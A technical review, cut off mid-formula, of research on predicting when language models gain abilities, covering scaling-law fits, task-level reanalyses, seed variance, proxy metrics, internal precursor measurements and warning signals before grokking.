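Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). They related the share of benchmark questions that a model gets wrong to its validation loss, which is its loss on text kept out of training:

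error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

L is the validation loss, and ε is the error rate of a model whose loss is very high. The constants k and γ set how much and how quickly the error falls as the loss improves. The earlier formula for all-or-nothing scoring is a special case in which ε and k equal 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to the average error on 17 tasks, using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the average for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with about 24 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. For models trained on RedPajama, the relative error was 0.05%. The same method did much worse on single tasks. On HellaSwag, the relative error was 26% for RedPajama and 82% for RefinedWeb. If the true error rate were 30%, a relative error of 82% would mean a forecast of about 55% or 5%.

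Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, which doesn't help someone who wants to predict a single ability. Even the prediction of the average depended heavily on one model. Leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit increased the compute horizon to about 280 and raised the relative error from 0.05% to 10.64%.

The 17 tasks were also a favourable selection from 46. Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance on it. This filter reduces noise, but it removes the tasks on which small models show no ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast similarly left out the hardest programming problems.

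### The reanalysis of all 46 tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the full set. They asked whether the scores on each task follow

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

where y is the score, x is the validation loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. (They label x as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, but the original formula uses the loss itself.) They call this linear scaling, because a plot of y against exp(c · x) is a straight line. Scores on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed this form closely. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five categories of irregular behaviour.

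| Category | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable (18 tasks) | It improves along the fitted curve |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear trend |
| Breakthrough | It rises in an S shape that is hard to extrapolate |

Their discussion gives a single total for the five irregular categories, without separating jumps from noise and decline. Only the breakthrough category describes a jump, and the other four also contain tasks, so fewer than 28 of the failures were jumps. "Breakthrough" is also a looser term than "capability jump", because an S-shaped curve can begin well above chance.

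Lourie and colleagues classified the curves of existing models and didn't score any forecasts of jumps, so the 39% measures how often one formula fits, not how often predicted jumps occur.

A task's scores can follow the formula and still jump. If c is −3, a model that scores 1 point above chance at a loss of 3.5 would score about 4.5 points above chance at 3.0 and 20 points above at 2.5. Anyone who tested only models with losses above 3.5 would see an almost flat line. Some tasks that don't follow the formula are still easy to predict. A forecaster could extend a steady decline, or an S-shaped curve if they knew the right one. Some tasks that showed no trend may jump at a lower loss than any model in the study had reached.

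### How the validation text and the test change the trend

There is no obvious rule for choosing a shared validation text for comparing models trained on different data. Lourie and colleagues compared web text from C4 with code in 100 programming languages. Switching between them changes each model's horizontal position on the plot but not its benchmark score.

On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama fell on the same curve of score against validation loss when the validation text was C4. With code as the validation text, the C4 models seemed to do much better, even at a worse validation loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the validation text was C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was code.

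When researchers compare model families by their loss on a shared text, as the fine-tuning study and the study of loss thresholds both propose, the choice of text can determine which training data appears to produce an ability sooner. A loss threshold for a jump in performance likewise applies only to the text on which researchers measured the loss.

The details of the test matter too. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appear in DataDecide, a set of small models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained on many different datasets. They calculated the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints so that both sets of models could share an axis, and they highlight three tasks on which the trends differed:

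- On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in the models from Gadre and colleagues but improved cleanly in DataDecide. The two versions of the test had different numbers of answer options.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend. Their losses covered too narrow a range, and a trend appeared across the wider range of the other models.
- On MMLU, performance improved in both sets, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

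The testing programs also differed in their prompts, the number of worked examples, and whether the model chose from listed options or completed a sentence. One program had incorrect answer labels for a test of social reasoning, so Lourie and colleagues left that test out of their analysis. With wrong labels, a model that gets better at a task can appear to get worse.

The BoolQ result matters most for predicting jumps, because it shows that a flat line can hide an improvement that is already under way.

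### Two-peaked outcomes across seeds

Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, so they can't distinguish the effect of size from luck. Zhao and four co-authors measured the effect of luck by training 200 or more small models at each size, identical except for the random seed. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models mostly right and others mostly wrong. As size increased, the scores of models sharing one seed number could improve steadily, while the scores of those sharing another jumped suddenly.

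The most common result switched abruptly from failure to success at a certain model size. However, the share of models that succeeded, meaning they scored above 20%, mostly rose gradually with size, as did their average score. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where success first became possible, though most models succeeded only at larger sizes. A jump in a single series of models can therefore reflect a gradual change in the probability of success.

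The results also formed two clusters when scored by the highest loss on any token of each correct answer. Because that measure is continuous, the clusters were not just a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

They found similar clusters in a language model. Pretraining one 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using 80 different seeds, and continued training each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster scored close to 0% and the other 25% or more. With more than 20% MMLU, all 80 versions scored around 25% or higher, and so did a 1.5-billion-parameter model with only 10% MMLU.

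In this experiment, a model that moves from one cluster to the other may have learned only the required answer format, and no new knowledge. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, and the models near 0% were failing to answer in that format. In a third experiment, which avoids this problem, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a wrong one. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences that distinguished the two, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

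When runs of the same size cluster around two very different scores, this limits how accurately anyone can forecast a single run, even if they understand the effect of scale. If 60% of runs at some size will score 90% and the rest will score 10%, the average is 58%, which no run will score. A forecast of 58% would be wrong by 32 points for the successful runs and by 48 points for the others. A forecast of 90% would be exactly right for most runs and wrong by 80 points for the rest. An 80% interval would have to include both scores, so it would be almost useless. The forecaster can do better by stating the probability of success, but checking that probability requires many runs.

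Luck may also explain some of the irregular curves among the 46 tasks. Suppose that the probability of success at three successive sizes is 30%, 50% and 70%, and that researchers train one model at each size. They have a 30% chance of seeing a success followed by a failure at the next size, which looks like a decline, and a 49% chance of seeing failure and then lasting success, which looks like a clean breakthrough. Zhao and co-authors observed a real case of the first kind. On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as models became wider, because the share of runs that succeeded fell temporarily. The accuracy of the successful models increased throughout.

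Larger models succeeded more reliably in most of these experiments, so this problem should be worst near the size at which an ability first becomes common. That is also where a forecast of a jump would be most useful. To narrow the forecast, researchers need evidence from the run itself, such as an internal change that comes earlier in runs that jump earlier.

### Better curves and better-tuned models

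Some of the irregularity comes from the fitting method. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the claim that task performance is unreliable to predict. They leave out the loss and predict accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance is 0. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula has the same form as the one OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's success on programming problems.

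Krajewski and colleagues used models trained with up to 6·10^21 FLOPs to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the mean absolute error was 2.0 points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, where several other studies found jumps. The models shared a design and a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, which removes some of the variation in the 46-task data. But they used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, so their forecasts start after a model has begun to do the task.

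In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Lourie, Hu, Cho and two colleagues later replaced the formula with a more flexible method, a small neural network that learns from the accuracy curves of 144 training runs on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted accuracy for the rest with an average error of 2.0 points. An S-shaped curve based on loss had an average error of 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network's 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores.

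This suggests that some extrapolations fail because the formula is rigid. But low average errors don't show that the network can predict jumps, because scores on some tasks barely changed. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from earlier runs would have given an error of only 3.9 points, compared with the network's 2.0.

Poorly chosen training settings are another source of noise, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law even for loss. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the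 best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

Gadre and colleagues tuned their settings at one ratio of text to parameters and reused them at the others, so poor tuning may have contributed to the irregular results on the 46 tasks. The 2026 experiments can't show how much it contributed, because they measured loss instead of task performance. They also showed that small errors build up even when researchers extrapolate from well-tuned models.

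### Scoring a model on solutions it could not write

A more basic problem is that a benchmark score contains almost no information about a model that fails every question. Patel and colleagues address this with proxy metrics. They give the model a problem and an expert's written solution, then measure how well it predicts each token of that solution, without having it generate any text. Each prediction is based on the expert's earlier steps, so a mistake in the second line doesn't carry over into the third. A model that could never have found the solution may still predict a step well from the ones before it.

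For each token t, they calculate a measure m_t, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable choices. They then take a weighted average over the solution:

proxy = Σ(m_t · w_t) / Σw_t

The weights w_t can, for example, emphasise rare tokens or places where the model is uncertain. Almost any model can predict a comma or a common word, so predicting them correctly is little evidence of ability. If a model predicts three common tokens correctly but misses a rare one, its unweighted accuracy is 75%. With a weight of 0.2 on each common token and 1 on the rare one, its accuracy is 37.5%. Patel and colleagues combine ten measures with eight weightings to get 80 proxy metrics, all from a single pass through the solution. They use only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than using all of it.

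The expert can be a person, but in the main experiments stronger language models wrote the solutions. The researchers kept solutions with wrong answers, since real experts also make mistakes. Like hints, the method is unsuitable for an ability that nobody has demonstrated.

Two experiments show that these metrics detect differences that other measures miss. In the first, Patel and colleagues used models with as few as 4 million parameters to predict which of 25 training datasets would produce the best one-billion-parameter models. With about 1/100,000 of the larger models' compute, the best proxy ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly. Matching that accuracy with the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

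The second experiment ranked 18 finished models on difficult reasoning tests. A learned combination of the proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' scores on tests that the researchers had not used to choose the combination. The correlation was 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text and 0.54 for a single proxy, so the useful information is spread across several metrics. Both experiments predict which dataset or model is better, not when an ability will appear.

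### The OLMo-3-7B test

Patel and colleagues also tested extrapolation within one training run. For ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they used checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B up to step 80,000 to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. *Olmo 3* reports 4,194,304 tokens per step, so the model had seen about 336 billion tokens by step 80,000, less than 6% of the main pretraining stage. The prediction reaches about 1.32 million steps ahead, which is 0.93 of an epoch.

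They chose a proxy for each benchmark without looking at the final result. They fitted curves to the first half of the early checkpoints, kept the proxy that best predicted the second half, and refitted its curve to all the early checkpoints. They compared this method with one curve based on loss and another based on the number of training steps, a stand-in for compute. The table gives the errors in percentage points of accuracy.

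| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

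As fractions, the mean errors are 0.024, 0.059 and 0.055. The proxy was the most accurate of the three on five benchmarks, loss on three and compute on two. The proxy's main advantage was avoiding very large errors. Its worst was 6.9 points, compared with 13.1 for loss and 12.9 for compute. Still, these results come from one run of one model, with one final checkpoint per benchmark, and Patel and colleagues didn't systematically test how much the results depend on the choice of step 80,000.

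The test may also be easier than a real forecast. The fitted curve converts a proxy value into an accuracy, so someone at step 80,000 would first have to predict the proxy's value at step 1.4 million. Patel and colleagues describe no such prediction in this test, and they appear to have used the value measured at that point. The curve based on loss has the same advantage, but the one based on compute does not, because a real forecaster would also know the number of steps in advance.

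Whether the test involved a capability jump depends on the model's accuracy at step 80,000, which Patel and colleagues don't list. By then the model almost certainly scored above chance on six of the ten benchmarks: ARC Easy, BoolQ, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. All six passed Gadre and colleagues' filter, so a model with 154 million parameters had already scored 10 points above chance on each. That model was trained on at most 99 billion tokens. OLMo-3-7B has about 45 times as many parameters and had been trained on more than three times as much text by step 80,000.

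MMLU is the most plausible candidate for a jump among the other four, because its scores have jumped in other model families. If OLMo-3-7B was still scoring at chance on MMLU at step 80,000, a prediction error of 0.1 points would be remarkable. Without the accuracy at that step, however, the result can't count as a predicted jump. The method also requires accuracy to have started rising, because a flat curve contains no information about how the proxy relates to later success. The test is good evidence that researchers can extrapolate an improvement that has already begun, but it doesn't show that they can predict the start of one.

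In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues used six difficult reasoning benchmarks, including competition mathematics and programming. They fitted the growth of their proxy for accuracy up to training step 350,000 and predicted its value at step 1.3 million. The average error was 3% of the proxy's range over training. Smooth growth in the proxy could provide early evidence of progress on a hard task. However, they didn't convert these predictions into accuracy, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that accuracy on hard reasoning tests can be extrapolated.

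During post-training, the proxy's rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.84 across five of the six benchmarks. The comparison excluded the sixth, SuperGPQA, because the model barely improved on it. Including it could have shown whether the proxy keeps rising when the ability doesn't.

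## Internal measurements tested on 120 jumps in small transformers

Forecasts based on benchmark scores or proxy metrics can only extend progress that has already begun. While accuracy is still flat, a forecaster could look inside the network for a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before accuracy jumps. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, compared five candidate indicators on 120 jumps in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One often changed before the jump, but none could reliably predict which ability would appear next.

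### The experiment

Billa trained one model at each of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters. Each model learned eight tasks at once, each at three levels of difficulty. A program generated 64 new problems for every training step, with all 24 combinations of task and level equally likely. The three smaller models trained for 100,000 steps and the two larger ones for 200,000. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000 and less often after that, which gave about 206 checkpoints for each shorter run and 255 for each longer one.

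In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, a jump occurs when accuracy rises above 10% and stays there for five consecutive checkpoints. A revised version requires at least 50% accuracy at three consecutive checkpoints. The table gives the resulting dates for the hardest level of each task in the smallest model.

| Task | Easiest level | Hardest level | Jump at step (first version) | Jump at step (revised) |
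|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3 digits | 8 digits | 300 | 800 |
| Reverse | 3 digits | 8 digits | 600 | 700 |
| Compare two numbers | 1 digit | 3 digits | 500 | 300 |
| Parity (odd or even count) | 4 bits | 8 bits | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Add | 1 digit each | 3 digits each | 12,000 | 19,500 |
| Remainder after division | by 2 to 7 | by 13 to 23 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Sort | 3 numbers | 8 numbers | 18,000 | 1,800 |
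| Multiply | 1 digit each | 2 digits each | 44,500 | never |

The new rule can't explain all the differences. A model that solves half the problems also solves more than a tenth of them, so a higher accuracy threshold should only make the jump later. Yet all 15 jump dates for sorting (three levels in five models) are about 5 to 10 times earlier in the revised version. Either the two tables describe different runs or one of them contains errors, so the study's exact figures deserve some caution.

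The 10% level is also too low for some tasks. Parity has two possible answers and comparison has three, so a model can pass by learning the answer format and guessing. On the easiest remainder problems, always answering 0 is right about 30% of the time. These cases account for 35 of the 120 events, and some of those 35 may not be capability jumps.

Billa estimates that the 120 events amount to about 40 independent ones (eight tasks in five models), because the three levels of a task are closely related. The true number may be lower, because all the events come from five training runs, and anything unusual in one run can affect all eight tasks.

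### The five measurements

The first measurement, RankMe, is a form of effective rank. For each input, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Billa put the final layer's hidden states for 200 problems from one task into a table and calculated its singular values σ, which measure how strongly the hidden states extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

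RankMe = exp(−Σ sᵢ · log sᵢ), where sᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

Each s is one direction's share of the total. If two directions have 50% each, RankMe is exactly 2. If all 128 directions available in the smallest model have equal shares, RankMe is 128. A value near 2 can also come from one dominant direction and a few weak ones. Shares of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, for example, give 2.03.

The local learning coefficient measures how freely the parameters can change without making the model worse, and a lower coefficient means that more changes are harmless. It is defined using the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the current loss. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. In a model with two parameters and a loss of x² + y², these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect,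 they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½.

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use an estimate based on random sampling:

λ ≈ nβ · (average loss at nearby settings − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data samples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours settings with low loss. Billa used the same type of estimate, with 500 sampling steps at each checkpoint.

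Two other measurements concern gradients, the directions in which training examples push the parameters. Fisher effective rank applies the RankMe idea to the gradients of individual problems, to estimate how many distinct directions they push in. Gradient covariance rank does something similar for batches, but Billa calculated it from only the first 50,000 parameters, which is 12% of the smallest model and less than 0.1% of the largest. The last measurement tracks the largest values of the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters.

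### Which measurements changed first

Billa compared how each measurement and the model's performance changed from one checkpoint to the next. He then shifted one series against the other by up to 20 checkpoints in either direction to find the shift with the strongest correlation. A measurement counted as a precursor if this shift put it ahead of performance and the correlation was stronger than 0.3, whether positive or negative. The table shows the first version's results for the smallest model.

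| Measurement | Share of cases in which it led | Computing time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 86% | 1 second |
| Fisher effective rank | about 62% | 85 seconds |
| Gradient covariance rank | about 50% | 15 seconds |
| Hessian | 17% | 30 seconds |
| Local learning coefficient | 0% (0 of 24) | 11 seconds |

RankMe led performance by a median of about 700 steps. The local learning coefficient changed at the same time as performance in 23 of the 24 cases and after it in the other. The 50% for gradient covariance is about what chance would produce, because 20 of the 41 possible shifts count as a lead, so a strong correlation at a random shift would lead 49% of the time. The Hessian and gradient covariance rates may not be comparable with the others, since Billa lists those two computations only for the Pythia language models.

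The percentages are also based on few cases. In the revised version, RankMe's rate in the smallest model is 71%, or 5 of 7 tasks. If the earlier 86% was 6 of 7, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to nearly 100%.

The lead became less common in larger models. In the first version, the rate fell from 87.5% at 1.8 million parameters to 37.5% at 7.4 million and 25% at 25 million. Billa attributes the decline to a collapse in RankMe within about the first 200 steps on every task. The larger models learn easy tasks at about that time, so the collapse and the jump are hard to separate.

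On hard tasks, which models learn later, the first version reports rates of 100% in the two smallest models and 75% in the next two. The revised version reports 100% at all five sizes (14 of 14 cases), but only after reclassifying sorting as easy. If sorting still counted as hard, the rate would be 75% in the three larger models. Billa justifies the change partly by noting that models learn sorting too quickly for RankMe to recover first. The hard class therefore consists of tasks with late jumps, where almost any early event has time to occur before the jump.

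### What the early collapse means

On remainder problems, RankMe fell to about 2 at every model size. Billa suggests this is because remainders can be arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock, and a circle needs two dimensions. But the collapse is over long before the smallest model learns the hardest remainder problems at about step 16,000, so the low rank can't mean the model has already found this solution.

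*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports a similar collapse and offers a more general explanation. The main experiment trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16 and give the remainder after division by 17. Within about 50 steps, the model was repeating the same output about 80% of the time. Its hidden states at different output positions had become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Both effects faded as performance improved, and both appeared early in the training of the Pythia and OLMo language models. The collapse therefore seems to be a common feature of early training, which makes it weak evidence that any particular ability is coming.

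A more specific measurement gave a clearer signal. In a transformer, attention determines which earlier tokens contribute to each output. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the right tokens:

progress = attention on the relevant tokens / total attention

To calculate the sum of the third and fourth numbers, for example, the model needs to attend to those two. The share of attention on the relevant tokens was already rising between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. When the researchers multiplied attention to these tokens by 10 from the start, the model learned faster and the collapse was milder. When they reduced it, learning took longer. These interventions are good evidence that slow learning of attention causes the delay. But researchers must know the correct solution to decide which tokens are relevant, so they can't make this measurement for an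 ability whose mechanism nobody understands.

Billa's own test of causation gave less clear results. The collapse was usually strongest in the layers nearest the output, so an experiment in the revised version froze one layer's parameters for the first 1,000 steps. In the smallest model, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, and freezing the input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. But freezing the output layer also let the model learn two-digit multiplication, which it had never mastered in the normal run. In the 7.4-million-parameter model, freezing either layer made addition appear earlier, a result Billa calls inconclusive.

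### Why a precursor is not a forecast

The correlation method needs the complete record of a run, including the jump. Suppose RankMe dips at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000, and accuracy jumps at step 6,700. Afterwards, a researcher can match the last dip to the jump and report a lead of 700 steps. Someone watching at step 1,000 would have seen a similar dip but couldn't have known that the jump was 5,700 steps away. The method also accepts correlations in either direction, so an observer wouldn't know whether to watch for a rise or a fall.

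A precursor rate of 86% therefore doesn't mean that an alarm based on RankMe would be right 86% of the time. To measure the alarm's accuracy, researchers would also have to test a fixed alarm rule on runs where the ability never appears, as some studies of grokking do. Billa's data are almost useless for this because nearly every ability eventually appeared. The one exception in the revised version is two-digit multiplication in the smallest model. RankMe collapsed there too, so an alarm based on the collapse would have been false.

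That case also shows that smoother metrics can be misleading. The average log-probability of the correct answers had moved halfway to its final value by step 1,500, but accuracy never reached 50% in 100,000 steps.

Even a reliable lead of 700 steps would be short. It is 0.7% of the smallest model's run and covers about 45,000 training problems, or fewer than 1,900 of each kind. After step 10,000, checkpoints are at least 500 steps apart, so the lead spans at most 1.4 intervals between them. It can't be expressed in epochs because the models train on fresh data.

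### Predicting which ability comes next

Billa also tested whether 13 internal measurements could predict the order of jumps. They included the time of the RankMe collapse, the speed of recovery from it and the similarity of gradients from different tasks. None preceded the jump in more than 69% of cases across all model sizes.

The lowest value that RankMe reached during the collapse looked more promising. Within each model, it had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.90 with the order in which abilities appeared. Billa then tested how often this value correctly predicted which of two tasks would come first. Random guessing would be right half the time.

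| Pairs compared | Correct order, first version |
|---|---|
| One easy task and one hard task | 88% |
| Two hard tasks | 78% |
| Two easy tasks | 27% |
| Tasks whose order reverses between model sizes | 26% |

The 88% is much less useful than it looks, because you can guess that a network will learn to copy digits before it learns to multiply without looking inside it. In the first version's table of jump dates, always guessing that the hard task comes later gives the right order for about 90% of pairs of one easy and one hard task. In the revised version, RankMe's score rises to 93%, but the same guess would be right every time at the hardest level, where every hard task comes later than every easy one in all five models.

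When two tasks are similarly difficult, this simple guess no longer helps, and RankMe's predictions are also much worse. The 78% for hard tasks comes largely from sorting, clearly the easiest of them, and multiplication, clearly the hardest. Without sorting, the revised figure is 69%. The 27% for easy tasks may partly reflect ties. In the first version, 10 of the 12 easy combinations in the largest model have a jump at step 200, and a tie has no correct order to predict. The revised figure for easy tasks is 52%, about as good as guessing.

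Pairs of tasks whose learning order changes between model sizes are the hardest test, because a fixed difficulty ranking can't predict the change. In the first version, for example, the smallest model learns three-digit addition before the hardest remainder problems, and the next larger model learns them in the opposite order. RankMe predicted the direction of such changes only 26% of the time in both versions. Some of these reversals may be due to chance rather than size, since Billa trained only one model at each size.

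### The failure on Pythia

Billa then looked for the same signals in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using seven sets of test prompts. These covered grammar, word analogies, arithmetic, learning from examples in the prompt, factual recall, logic and general text. The early collapse appeared again in the two smaller models, where RankMe fell by 50% to 75% within the first 128 steps.

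RankMe did not reliably change before performance. In the 160-million-parameter model, it changed after performance, and in the 410-million-parameter model the results were inconsistent. For the largest model, Billa chose 17 checkpoints around a known jump in arithmetic at about step 65,000, but RankMe for arithmetic did not change distinctively there.

Billa attributes this to prompts that didn't match Pythia's training data closely enough. The small models trained on the same kinds of problems Billa used to measure RankMe, so learning a task directly changed the hidden states for that task. Pythia learned from varied text, in which many abilities develop together without clear boundaries. Some prompt sets were also very small, with only 16 examples for learning from the prompt and 26 for logic, which makes the measurements noisy.

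The spacing of checkpoints is another possible reason. A lead of 700 steps would usually be missed because Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Billa estimated values between checkpoints, but interpolation can't recover a brief change that no checkpoint recorded. The result doesn't rule out a short lead in language models. But if the training-data explanation is right, closer checkpoints alone wouldn't make the method work.

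### The contrast with earlier work on the learning coefficient

In Billa's experiments, the local learning coefficient did not change before behaviour did. In the first version of the paper, Billa writes that Hoogland and colleagues found the coefficient changing first, and attributes the difference to training on many tasks instead of one. But Hoogland and colleagues claim only that the changes coincide, so the two studies conflict less than Billa suggests.

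Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and divided its 50,000 training steps into five stages at plateaus in the coefficient. In the first stage, up to step 900, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases, and by step 17,000 it could use patterns from earlier in the text. They found no significant change in the last stage. Some stages last thousands of steps, so this comparison is much coarser than Billa's search for leads of a few hundred steps.

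Another model, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. Over two stages, the model's coefficient fell by about 56 while its loss fell by only 0.12. The model also became worse at handling unusually large inputs over those stages, which the average loss did not show.

The coefficient can therefore detect a change without anyone specifying the ability in advance, whereas Billa's version of RankMe needs examples of each task. This would help with abilities that nobody has thought to test. But Hoogland and colleagues located the stages by smoothing the curve from the whole run, so their method, like Billa's, identifies a transition only in retrospect.

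## Warning signals before grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples but learns to answer new ones only much later, and under slightly different settings it may never learn to. Grokking experiments can therefore provide what Billa's study lacked, which is runs with no jump in performance. Several signals change long before the jump, but in the studies that also examined runs with no jump, many of these signals changed in those runs too.

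### From memorising to generalising

Addition modulo 97 is a standard example of grokking. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 96 and gives the remainder after division by 97, so the answer to 60 + 50 is 13. There are 9,409 such problems. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of them and tested the networks on the rest. All 30 networks had memorised their training problems by step 250, but 29 of them reached 95% test accuracy only between steps 6,500 and 21,000, depending on the seed. The other still hadn't reached it when training ended at step 25,000.

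The networks that generalise have found a rule. They represent each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles, and a full turn brings the sum back to zero as 97 does. A common explanation for the delay is weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step (by 0.1% in these transformers). Memorising thousands of answers takes larger parameters than a rule that produces them, so the shrinkage slowly favours the rule. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) identifies the weight norm, the overall size of the parameters, as a causal control on the delay. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler type of network in Mehendale and Chopra's study grokked at about the same time without it.

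Training accuracy stays near 100% throughout the delay, so it can't show whether a jump is close or will happen at all. Test accuracy shows the jump only once it has begun. The 29 transformers averaged 16% test accuracy 3,000 steps before they reached 95%, while guessing would give about 1%. An alarm 1,000 steps before the 95% mark may therefore come when the jump is well under way.

### Transitions that give warning and transitions that need not

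Physics offers a reason to expect warning signals. Imagine a ball at the bottom of a bowl. If something pushes it a small distance x from the bottom, it rolls back at a speed that depends on the curvature k of the bowl:

dx/dt = −k · x

The ball's distance from the bottom of the bowl shrinks as exp(−kt), so recovery takes a time of about 1/k. If the bowl gradually flattens until the ball can roll away, k falls and recovery slows. When k falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the recovery time grows from about 10 steps to about 100. Random jostling also moves the ball further, because the variance of its position is proportional to 1/k. Physicists call the slower recovery critical slowing down, and ecologists and climate scientists look for it before tipping points.

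Other transitions can happen without warning. Suppose the ball sits in a small hollow, with a deeper valley on the far side of a ridge. Random knocks move it around until one carries it over the ridge. The hollow doesn't have to flatten first, so the ball can recover from small pushes as quickly as ever until it escapes.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that grokking can work in this second way. The knocks come from the random choice of training examples in each batch. If τ is the average time to escape, then

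log τ = log τ₀ + ΔE/T

Here ΔE is the effective height of the ridge, and τ₀ is a constant. T is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If ΔE/T is 5, doubling the batch size raises it to 10 and makes the average wait about 150 times longer.

This was tested on a linear network with only 170 parameters. From an ordinary random start, the network found the best solution in about 10 epochs. When started in an inferior solution, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. Across a range of learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time followed the formula closely (R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit).

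However, a formula for the average wait doesn't predict when a single run will escape. In the simplest theory of such escapes, the chance of escaping is the same at every moment, no matter how much time has passed. Under that theory, if the average wait is 5,500 epochs, 90% of escapes fall between about 280 and 16,500 epochs.

It isn't clear how much ordinary grokking resembles this experiment. Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately put the network in the trap, and their linear network cannot memorise its training data. They acknowledge rival accounts, including one in which researchers found no barrier and compared grokking to the slow settling of glass. They also suggest that "grokking" may refer to several different mechanisms. It is therefore unclear from theory whether there should be a warning.

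### Losses that start to move together

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) use the losses on individual examples to look for the start of a transition. Memorising one example mainly changes the loss on that example, but a new skill helps with many examples, so their losses should start to rise and fall together as the network begins to learn it. This can happen before the average loss improves.

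They record the loss ℓ of each example in a fixed probe set over a sliding window of training steps. For every pair of examples i and j, they calculate the covariance, which measures how far the two losses move together:

C_ij = average of (ℓ_i − mean of ℓ_i) · (ℓ_j − mean of ℓ_j)

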